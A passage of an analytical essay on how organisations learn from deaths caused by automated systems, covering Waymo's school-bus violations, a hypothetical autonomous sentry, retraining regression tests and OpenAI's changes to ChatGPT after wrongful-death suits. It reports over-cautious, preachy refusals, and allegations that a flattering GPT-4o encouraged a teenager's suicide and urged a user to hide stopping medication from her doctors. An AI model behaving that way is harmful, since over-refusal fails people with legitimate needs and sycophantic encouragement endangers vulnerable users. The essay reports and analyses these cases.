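One of the January violations also had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Correcting the driving software wouldn't have prevented this if the car still relied on a person's wrong answer. The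 standby order in Iraq and the directive to 737 pilots had the same weakness, because each depended on somebody catching the machine's mistake with little time or information.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some merit, since five other vehicles, all evidently driven by people, passed the same bus that morning. But the law requires everyone to stop, and Waymo can correct its whole fleet, while nobody can do the same for Austin's drivers. Being better than the average driver is also a low standard for a car that has already stopped and only has to remain stopped.

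The district had asked Waymo to temporarily keep its cars off the road on school days from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. That comes to about 41 hours, or a quarter of the week, though it includes the busiest hours for a taxi company. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

A broader repair would have to cover the remote assistants as well as the driving software, including what the assistants can see, how Waymo trains them and whether one wrong answer from them should be enough to send a car past a bus. It is hard to estimate how long this would take. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026) and was still determining the probable cause in March. Its investigation of the Tempe crash took 20 months. If Waymo had accepted the restriction until investigators understood the problem, it might have lost those hours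 for more than a school year.

### When a quick repair is worth making

Narrow patches are still sometimes appropriate. A patch can be ready the same night, while redesigning a system takes months or years. Engineers can test a small change fairly thoroughly because they know what it should affect, and they can easily reverse it if it goes wrong. A larger change is more likely to cause regressions, especially if it involves retraining. A team that tries to remove every possible cause may also overcorrect.

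Repairing a system quickly can matter more than repairing it completely. In 1991 a software correction for Patriot reached the battery a day too late to save the soldiers the battery was meant to protect. In 2003 Patriot shot down the F/A-18 only eleven days after the Tornado, which was too little time for anyone to redesign the system.

The danger is that the patch delays the real repair. Suppose the army needs $T$ weeks to repair the cause of the farmer's death, and that until then the sentries aim at unarmed people at a rate of $r$ a week. A patch leaves a fraction $f$ of that risk, but because the problem now seems less urgent, the full repair takes $D$ weeks longer. The patch reduces the expected number of errors if

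$$f\,r\,(T+D) < r\,T, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad D < \frac{1-f}{f}\,T$$

At the rate assumed earlier, the sixty sentries make one such error every 42 weeks. If the full repair takes 26 weeks, the army should expect about 0.62 errors while it waits. A patch that halves the risk reduces this to 0.31 if the full repair still arrives on time. If the patch delays the repair by more than 26 weeks, the army should expect more deaths than it would with no patch. A patch that removes a tenth of the risk is worth having only if it delays the full repair by less than three weeks.

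This calculation assumes that the sentries keep firing in the meantime. A temporary restriction may do better than any patch, because it can bring the risk close to zero before anyone understands the cause. Its drawbacks depend on what the machine was doing. Grounding a few hundred airliners is expensive, but their passengers can take other flights, whereas switching off Patriot leaves troops exposed to missiles. A patch is therefore much easier to justify for Patriot than for the 737 MAX or Waymo's cars, which their owners could have taken out of service at little risk to anyone.

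Whoever installs a patch can write down the assumptions it depends on and test them first. A short drill with the launchers on standby might have shown that an officer could order "ready" without meaning "fire". Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, given them the bulletin and then failed the sensor without warning. The buses already had cameras, so Waymo needed no experiment. It could have agreed with the district in November to take its cars off the road during school hours if there was one more violation after the update. The restriction would then have begun the morning after the 1 December citation.

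## Overcorrection: how much one death can teach

One death is weak evidence of how often a system kills, but it can be enough to prove that a particular failure exists. Before the farmer died, the army could reasonably have doubted that a sentry would ever shoot a man for carrying a hoe. His death proved that one could, but nobody knew whether it would happen again next month or in ten years.

*Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on organisational learning, makes a similar distinction between two views of rare events. One treats them as probabilities, usually worked out from how often they happen, and the other treats them as occasions for making sense of something unique. An organisation that confuses the two may treat proof of one failure as proof that the whole system is deadly, and overcorrect, making a change so strong or so broad that it causes more harm elsewhere than it prevents.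 Uber made this kind of mistake before anyone had died, when it suppressed its car's emergency braking to reduce false alarms.

### What one death does to the estimate

Suppose a company expects its driverless cars to kill one person per 100 million miles. That is close to the rate for American drivers, which *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, puts at 1.09. If one of the cars kills somebody when the fleet has driven only 2 million miles, the observed rate jumps from zero to 50 deaths per 100 million miles. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because the fleet has driven too few miles.

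A better estimate combines the record with what the company already had reason to believe. In the gamma-Poisson model, deaths occur at random at some steady but unknown rate, and the earlier belief counts as if the company had already seen $a$ deaths in $b$ miles. After $k$ new deaths in $m$ new miles, the estimated rate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{a+k}{b+m}$$

The important number is $b$, the amount of driving the earlier belief is worth. Miles in the table are in units of 100 million, so a belief worth 10 million miles counts as 0.1 deaths in 0.1 units.

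| What the earlier belief is worth | Calculation | New estimate, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion miles | (10 + 1) / (10 + 0.02) | 1.10 |
| 100 million miles | (1 + 1) / (1 + 0.02) | 1.96 |
| 10 million miles | (0.1 + 1) / (0.1 + 0.02) | 9.2 |

The same death can leave the estimate almost unchanged, double it or multiply it by nine. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* makes a similar point about people, whose reactions to a rare event depend above all on what they believed beforehand and how strongly. After a crash, a company will want to count every simulated mile as evidence and its critics will want to count none. This is a disagreement about $b$, though both sides may think they are arguing about the crash.

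Even the middle estimate is very uncertain. If the earlier belief carried as much weight as 100 million miles of driving, the model gives a 95% chance that the true rate lies between about 0.24 and 5.5, so it could be about a quarter of what the company expected or more than five times as high.

The death could also be bad luck. Cars with exactly the expected rate of deaths have about a 2% chance of killing someone in their first 2 million miles. But if fifty companies with such cars each drove that far, there would be a 63% chance of at least one death, and the news would focus on the company whose car was involved.

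### Why a clean record proves so little

If the true rate is $\lambda$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $\lambda$, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

This is the rule of three. It is also why the army would need 15,000 trials without an error to show that its sentries err less than once in 5,000 sightings. The cars must drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone to show a rate below 1 death per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock get 275 million for the slightly higher American rate, and calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in about seven weeks.

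Showing an improvement is much harder. Kalra and Paddock find that if the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a company needs about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence. Even the 10,000 cars would take around five years to drive that far.

By then the company will have changed the software many times, and a mile is good evidence only about the software that drove it. The old record still applies after an update that redraws the passenger's map, but much of it no longer applies if the update retrains the pedestrian detector. One rough way to handle this is to count each old mile as a fraction of a mile. A company that decides to count its 100 million miles as 10 million after a major update moves from the second row of the table to the third, and the next early death will raise its estimate to 9.2 instead of 1.96.

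Discounting the death because it belonged to the old version, but keeping the miles, would make the cars look slightly safer than they did before they killed anyone. The second row would then show one death in 102 million miles, or 0.98 per 100 million. Engineers who have shown that a repair works can fairly give less weight to the failure it fixed, but they should also allow for new failures the repair may have introduced.

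Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, warn that organisations that constantly make small changes alter each situation before they can understand it, and so tend to drift at random instead of improving. They recommend fewer and larger changes, made one at a time. This advice is awkward after a death, because nobody should leave a fatal fault in place to get cleaner statistics. But after a safety repair, a company can delay optional updates for a while to see what the repair did.

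### Learning from a sample of one

Investigators can learn a lot about how a death happened without knowing how likely another one is. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), the classic paper on this, describes two strategies for organisations with little experience to go on. They can experience the event more richly or simulate experience they haven't had.

Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) explains that investigators get richer experience from an accident by treating it as a detailed story instead of a single data point, breaking it into many smaller events, and asking people with different expertise to interpret it. The farmer's death includes a permit that nobody entered, a hoe that scored 0.93 and an operator who was looking at another screen. All of these happen far more often than deaths do. Suppose the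 army now checks last year's permits and finds that the district issued 200, of which 12 reached the map. Investigating one death has then given it a sample of 200 permits and shown that 94% of them never reached the map.

The army can also look for near misses, such as the times an operator pressed the stop button just before a sentry fired at someone harmless. People can interpret near misses in opposite ways. Georgetown University's account of research on airline near misses describes a month of surveillance at four airports in which no aircraft collided on the taxiways, but aircraft at John F. Kennedy airport were within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions. An optimist can call that record proof that the system works. Similarly, each press of the stop button is a case in which the classifier alone would have killed someone, though an officer could see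 it as proof that the override works.

Counting only the failures can mislead, and the Flight Safety Foundation gives an example from air traffic control. In one sector, 70% of incidents involve aircraft that are climbing or descending, and in a second sector only 50% do. If aircraft spend 70% of their time climbing or descending in the first sector but only 10% in the second, the second sector has the problem, although most people would worry about the first. Similarly, if most of the sentries' errors happen at dawn, the army needs to know how many people cross the strip at dawn before it concludes that the light is the cause.

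Simulating experience means working through events that could have happened but didn't. Volvo did this when it varied Herzberg's path across the road 20 times. The army could change the hoe to a rake, put the permit on the map or give the operator three screens, and see in which versions the farmer survives. Nobody risks a court martial over a simulated death, and Levitt and March say such invented histories are less politically charged than real ones, although they introduce their own errors.

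March and colleagues also ask how organisations balance agreeing on what happened with getting it right. These aims can conflict badly after a death. The army, the district office and the manufacturer might all settle on "classifier error" because that explanation embarrasses each of them least, and never ask about the permits.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on a hot one again, but never sits on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) called this kind of learning the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) explains that someone who wrongly believes an option is bad avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct the belief.

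Suppose a company sends delivery robots along forty routes. Each trip has a 5% chance of a minor collision, whatever the route, and the company permanently closes a route after its first collision. After 14 trips on each open route, the company should expect to have closed about half of the forty. Its records will seem to show that it closed the right ones, because every closed route has had a collision and no open route has, even though all forty are equally safe.

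The company overestimates both the safety of the open routes and the danger of the closed ones. Further trips will correct the first error, but the second will persist because no robot will return to the closed routes. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who still choose a bad-looking option, but less often, and so gather less evidence about it.

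This problem is severe for the sentry. When it shoots a man, soldiers find out who he was, but when it holds its fire, he usually walks away and nobody learns whether he was a farmer or a scout. A stricter sentry therefore produces less of the evidence needed to tell whether it has become too strict. The same is true of Arkin and Ulam's adaptor once it has switched off a weapon for the rest of a mission, and of an over-cautious chatbot, whose developers never see how the conversations it refused would have gone.

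Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask whether to accept smaller risks in the short term for larger gains later. The hot stove effect is an argument for doing so, but a company could use it to excuse almost any death as necessary for progress. Before accepting such risks, it should collect whatever evidence it can get safely. A machine can record a decision without carrying it out, so the army could disconnect the guns, let the sentries keep scoring everyone who crosses the strip, and send soldiers to find out who those people are. Unlike a cat that has to sit on a stove to test it, the army could then learn whether a shooting would have been wrong without anyone being shot.

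People sometimes underreact to a bad result. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes a model in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. Someone who has just suffered a rare loss has few similar situations to draw on (fewer than five in the paper's example, compared with about 44 at other times) and is likely to give too little weight to the chance of another loss. An army could overreact or underreact to a death, so it needs to compare the harms of each.

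### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose the sentries assess 10,000 contacts (people who enter the strip), 100 of whom are real attackers, and the army is considering a higher threshold. These numbers are invented.

| | Old threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful engagements, among 9,900 harmless people | 10 | 2 |
| Threats detected, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Threats missed, out of 100 | 5 | 20 |

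The stricter threshold spares eight harmless people and lets through fifteen more attackers. It makes more mistakes overall, 22 instead of 15, but comparing the totals is useful only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Let $d$ be the average number of people on the army's side who die when a sentry misses an attacker, and let $w$ be how many of those deaths it would take to be as bad as one wrongful killing. If each wrongful engagement kills one person, the stricter threshold is better when

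$$8w > 15d$$

If all these deaths count equally, $w$ is 1 and the stricter threshold is right as long as a missed attacker kills fewer than about 0.53 people on average. At a depot with a strong fence and alert guards, most missed attackers might be caught later, and $d$ could be 0.1. The army would then save eight people and lose one or two. If a missed attacker usually gets through and kills one soldier, the army would lose fifteen people to save eight, so the old threshold saves more people. If he is driving a truck bomb that kills twenty, the old threshold saves far more.

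In practice, the army would know much less than this. It can count the farmers it has shot, but it may go years without seeing enough real attackers to tell 95% from 80%. The Flight Safety Foundation remarks that "the tragedy that is averted is a non-event". An officer who raises the threshold has a particular farmer in mind, but he has only an estimate of how many soldiers may die because of the change.

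### Whether killing wrongly is worse than failing to protect

Many people would set $w$ above 1, because they think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's example, a doctor has enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. He may give it to the five, but may not kill a healthy man to make medicine from his body, even if that would also save five.

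There are further reasons to lean the same way with the sentry. If it kills a farmer, the army alone is responsible for his death, whereas if an attacker gets past it and kills a soldier, most of the blame belongs to the attacker. The soldier is also armed, trained and paid to face that risk, unlike the farmer. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, anyone in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one.

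The strongest argument on the other side is that the army put those soldiers beside a fuel depot and told them the sentries would protect them, so weakening the sentries breaks a promise. And if villagers are sleeping next to the depot, the argument that soldiers have accepted the risk no longer applies.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman (2025) lists "risk transfer" among the things that a net failure rate leaves out. Lowering the threshold transfers risk from soldiers to farmers. The farmers have no say in where the threshold is set, which is a good reason to weigh their deaths more heavily, but not without limit. If $w$ is 2, the stricter threshold is right even when each missed attacker kills about one person. If each missed attacker has a truck bomb that kills twenty, $w$ would have to be nearly 40 to justify the stricter threshold, and it is hard to see how anyone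 could defend that weight to the soldiers' families.

The army may be able to avoid most of this choice. Only 23 of the 10,000 contacts, eight harmless people and fifteen attackers, score between the two thresholds. The army could have the sentry hold its fire for those 23 and call a soldier, acting as a decision-support system only in those cases. If the soldier judges 80% of each group correctly, the totals become about 92 threats detected and between three and four wrongful engagements. But the soldier would need more than six seconds, and a fast attacker might not allow that long.

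### When strong caution is right

After a death, an organisation usually has to act before it has any of these numbers. There is a good argument for strong action, because the failure is real, every copy of the system probably shares it, and a pause can be reversed.

Suppose the driverless car company drives 2 million miles a month. If its true rate is now 9.2 deaths per 100 million miles, another month of driving would cause about 0.18 deaths, compared with 0.02 if human drivers covered the same distance. A month's pause would therefore prevent about 0.16 deaths. If the cars are actually twice as safe as human drivers, the same pause would cause about 0.01 more deaths. If only lives matter, the company should pause even if it thinks its cars are ten times as likely to have the lower death rate as the higher one.

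A good average safety record wouldn't justify carrying on as before either. A fleet could kill fewer people than human drivers do and still consistently fail to recognise someone pushing a bicycle. Koopman argues that such concentrations of risk strongly affect whether people accept the cars. Once investigators have proved that the failure exists, the company doesn't need 300 million miles of driving data to decide to repair it.

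The case for caution gets weaker as a pause goes on. Kalra and Paddock point out that failing to recognise that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers would also be a serious error, because it would needlessly prolong the deaths those drivers cause. For weapons, the harm can come much sooner, since a soldier may die while a sentry is switched off, and the army can't undo that by switching it back on.

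A pause can also become permanent if nobody lifts it. The emergency limits on Patriot were still in force about 14 years later. The hot stove effect explains how that can happen, since a system that isn't operating gives nobody a reason to trust it again. The order that disarms the sentries should therefore expire after a fixed time, say eight weeks, unless an officer renews it. Before renewing it, the officer should have to look at what the disarmed sentries recorded.

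## Retraining a learned model after deaths: the case of ChatGPT

The army can tell in advance which sightings a higher sentry threshold will affect, but if it retrains the classifier instead, it has to find out afterwards what changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) explains that engineers discover a modern AI model's abilities after training, rather than building them line by line, and that further training can shift those abilities again. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha et al., 2026) also points out that comparing two versions of a program line by line is far easier than auditing the same change inside a model's weights.

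The difficulty comes from the shared weights. One small training step on picture $i$ changes the error on another picture $j$ by roughly

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_j \cdot \nabla L_i$$

where, as before, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, here for a single picture. If the two directions mostly agree, correcting picture $i$ also corrects picture $j$. If they are at right angles, $j$ stays as it was. If they conflict, $j$ gets worse.

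Suppose the army trains the classifier on pictures of hoes. If the model represents rakes very differently from hoes, the fix may not generalise to them, and the sentry may still shoot the next man with a rake. The fix may also generalise too far, so that the sentry mistakes a slung rifle for a hoe and lets an attacker through. The classifier may also get worse at something unrelated, such as recognising a person who is lying down, because the new pictures include nobody lying down. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots that forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. A common safeguard is to mix stored examples of the old tasks into the new training data.

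### Testing what the training changed

Engineers look for such damage with a regression suite, a set of cases, some from past incidents, that they run on every new version before release. They would add the farmer's picture, labeled with the correct answer, along with variations in the light, the distance and the tool. The suite also needs plenty of cases that the old version handled correctly, including men carrying rifles, because a sentry that never fired would pass a suite made up only of wrongful shootings.

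A chatbot needs more test runs than a classifier because it chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. If it gives a dangerous answer one time in a hundred, 20 runs have only an 18% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance requires about 300 runs.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends release gating, where a new version is released only if it meets set scores on chosen tests, along with versioned logs and a way to roll a system back. Combined with a staged release, rollback works well against faults introduced by an update. It is much less useful after a death, because the earlier version had the fatal fault.

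Lee and colleagues note that when a company builds its product on somebody else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, so last month's tests may have been run on a model that the product no longer uses.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter gate for humanoid robots that keep learning while in use. An update can improve a robot's overall performance and still remove a skill that it rarely needs but that matters for safety. Engineers would therefore list the safety measures they want to protect and reject any update that lowers one of them:

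$$m_k(\text{new}) \ge m_k(\text{old}) \quad \text{for every protected measure } k$$

Nguyen and colleagues know of no existing humanoid system that explicitly enforces such a rule. The rule would be awkward to apply strictly, because test scores vary by chance and a long list would block many harmless updates. Some forgetting is also necessary, since a robot with a new gripper should stop relying on what it learned about the old one. Writing the list may be the hardest part, because engineers often learn that a skill matters for safety only after someone is hurt because a robot lacked it.

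### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-documented public case of retraining after deaths concerns ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Unlike a weapon, ChatGPT produces text, and the user decides what to do about it. In these cases it was therefore closer to a decision-support system than to the sentry, although nobody at OpenAI approves each reply. OpenAI disputes in court that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicide and isolated him from the people close to him. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but didn't end them, because the company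 put continued engagement ahead of his safety.

On the same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which mentions recent "heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

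The model's weights don't change during a conversation, but it processes the earlier messages again before each reply. After hundreds of messages, that text is very different from a short exchange. The most likely explanation is that the safety training failed to generalise to long conversations, and that the model had learned how to respond to a first mention of suicide but had not reliably learned how to respond to later ones.

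OpenAI described a separate fault in the classifiers meant to block dangerous replies, which sometimes rated a message as less serious than it was and let through content they should have stopped. The company was therefore adjusting the classifiers' thresholds.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI eventually changed all four things the army could change after the farmer's death: rules, weights, live data and human procedures.

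OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that when its software detects signs of acute distress, it will pass the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user has selected. Reasoning models take longer to answer and followed safety guidelines more consistently in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can switch off features such as memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

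OpenAI then retrained GPT-5, the default model, and described the work in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which they call taxonomies. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or giving advice. In May 2026 the company reported further training and added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier chat.

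### The before-and-after figures

OpenAI published these results for suicide and self-harm in October 2025.

| What OpenAI tested | Compared with | Result | Who judged the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Before the new safeguards and model | 65% fewer replies that fell short | OpenAI, by its own estimate |
| 630 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired replies | Clinicians whom OpenAI recruited |
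| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 91% acceptable, up from 77% | OpenAI's automated graders |
| Difficult long conversations | No earlier score given | Over 95% reliable | OpenAI, by its own estimate |

Three kinds of measurement show an improvement, so it is probably real. On the automated test, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%, which is close to the 65% reduction estimated for real conversations.

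However, all three depend on OpenAI's own idea of a good reply, because the company used its taxonomies both to train the model and to evaluate it. The clinicians are a better check, but some of them may also have written ideal replies for the training. They agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, while random guessing between two options would produce agreement 50% of the time.

OpenAI also gave the 65% reduction without the rate it started from, and the starting rate matters at this scale. The company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week. If one in 10,000 of them received a seriously harmful reply, that would still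 be 135 people every week. (OpenAI warns that its detection also flags some harmless conversations, so the true number of people at risk is uncertain.)

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. The earlier score of 95% couldn't have risen by half, so the newer test must have been harder or have measured something else. OpenAI had warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable. A company is right to keep making its tests harder, but outsiders then can't use the results to identify a trend.

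Even perfect tests would show only that the model gives fewer bad replies. Showing that fewer people die would require knowing how often a bad reply contributes to a death, which nobody knows. OpenAI doesn't normally learn what happens to a user after a conversation ends. If the retraining prevented ten deaths a year, the drop would be too small to detect among the hundreds of thousands of suicides worldwide each year. This uncertainty also limits the case against ChatGPT. More than a million users a week show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent, so some would die soon after using it even if it helped them on average.

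A staged release could provide better evidence. OpenAI could give an update to a random tenth of its users first and let independent researchers compare the two groups on outcomes more common than death, such as whether people contact a helpline or say a week later that they are safe. This would raise serious privacy problems, and it would be wrong to withhold a repair already known to work, though most repairs reach some users before others anyway.

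### GPT-4o and complaints of over-caution

The Raines' complaint concerns GPT-4o, which had a warm and flattering style. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). The rule that sends sensitive conversations to another model then gave GPT-4o's users some protection.

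OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The announcement didn't mention the lawsuits. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. The withdrawal didn't cover other companies' products. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* tells software developers that they can still use the model through the API, which lets their programs send it requests.

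In the same announcement OpenAI promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses." It didn't say how many of these came from the safety training, but they are what we would expect from a fix that generalises too far. Such responses can fail a novelist writing about a suicide or a nurse who needs to know which dose of a drug is dangerous. They can also harm people in distress, who may give up on talking if every reply repeats a hotline number.

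OpenAI did test whether one of its later changes, the safety summaries, made ordinary chats worse. In May 2026 it compared ordinary chats with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference. This is a useful regression test, but it doesn't cover the retraining.

### Deaths after the first changes

Two suits filed in October 2026 concern deaths that occurred after the October 2025 retraining. Their allegations are unproven, but they raise the question of how much the retraining fixed.

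Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' claim that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. If the allegations are true, a rule for detecting acute distress might not have flagged these conversations, because people can ask about medication without sounding distressed.

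Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, more than two months after the withdrawal. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that three months of conversations about philosophy drew him towards suicide. They say he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. OpenAI sends alerts to parents who have linked their accounts.

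If the parents' account is right, the danger built up over months, through ideas that many teenagers discuss harmlessly. On 14 May, about three weeks after Mathias died, OpenAI announced the safety summaries, which it said were meant to address a similar problem. Any test suite built from incidents has the weakness that somebody must be harmed before a case is added.

### The defence and the courts

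OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI as also arguing that his own "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT contributed to the harm. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and its lawyers say that Adam disguised his intention to do so.

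*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, who found it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The Decoder reports that the family also says OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about the model's flattery and safety.

The hundred referrals are evidence that a safeguard often worked, and a jury may take them seriously. But OpenAI itself says a chatbot can answer correctly early in a conversation and dangerously much later, so the number of good replies doesn't show whether a bad one did harm. The full transcripts matter more. OpenAI filed them under seal and complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively. By December 2025, the family had chosen to keep only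 part of them sealed.

Many more suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate twelve of them and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The twelve may not all concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) says that the motion behind the order described eight suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

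In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In that case, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would generally bar using the retraining as proof that the earlier model was defective.

It is unsettled whether ChatGPT is legally a product, and a claim that a product is defective depends on the answer. In three Florida suits over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it isn't (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

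### What retraining doesn't reach

The families allege that bad replies were the immediate cause of the deaths, and retraining can make such replies rarer. They also allege earlier causes. Edelson told Fortune that the Raine case would put on trial whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version to market to win the AI race. Retraining does not change how the company decides when to release a model or what the model should be good at. If managers reward staff for longer conversations, the next model may become flattering again for the same reason as the last.

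In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and cares more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. The return of GPT-4o shows that holding attention and being helpful are hard to separate. Users said they missed the model's warmth, and a company can sincerely regard giving it back as helpful.

Wan's parents point to another decision that came before any training. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text that users can't override, but it gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that medication should have had a firm rule too. Their argument may go too far, since a chatbot that refused every question about medicines would fail many people who have no doctor to ask. But people at OpenAI chose which rules to make firm, and only they can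 change that choice.

OpenAI has made at least one change at this level. It added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. These additions will address the complaint about rushed releases only if a bad result can delay a launch.

State authorities are also challenging decisions that retraining does not change. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable people. The Habibs want damages, and they want ChatGPT to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that it is safe. OpenAI could impose the restriction quickly, but it would have to let outsiders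 decide when to lift it.

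## What no update can undo

OpenAI's retraining may save other people's lives, but it can't bring back Adam Raine. Every update has this limit. The army can give all sixty sentries a better classifier, but it will still have killed the farmer, and his widow will still be without him.

The army can reverse some of the other consequences. It can lower the threshold if it raised it too far, replace the household's lost income, and correct the sentry's log, which still lists the farmer as an armed intruder. But it can't stop being the organisation that killed him, which puts it in his family's debt. A neighbouring country's army that installed the same update might protect just as many people, but it would owe his widow nothing because it didn't kill him.

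### Whom an update benefits

An update benefits whoever crosses the strip next, but the army owes amends to particular people whose names it already has. A man who owes his neighbour $500 can't settle the debt by giving a stranger $500, or even $5,000. Similarly, the new classifier could save a hundred farmers without doing anything for the widow, except perhaps easing her fear for a son who still uses the irrigation gate.

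In *Moral repair*, the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker studies what people can do after a serious wrong. Her definition of amends, quoted in a review by Wilburn (2007) also titled *Moral Repair*, requires people to acknowledge responsibility for the wrong and to intend their actions to redress it. A system can be retrained without either condition being met.

Wilburn thinks Walker pays too little attention to improving the wrongdoer, since an admission gives little comfort if the wrongdoer is likely to do the same thing again. That is fair, and an apology from an army whose sentries still fire at people carrying hoes would be worth very little. Self-improvement makes amends easier to believe, but Wilburn agrees that it can't replace them.

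A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, may reply that all this focuses on the past, when nothing can help the farmer now. If $200,000 could either compensate his family or pay for fences and lights that would save two other people, a consequentialist would buy the fences and lights. This reasoning is surely right for the first night, because officers should disarm the other fifty-nine sentries before anyone drafts a letter.

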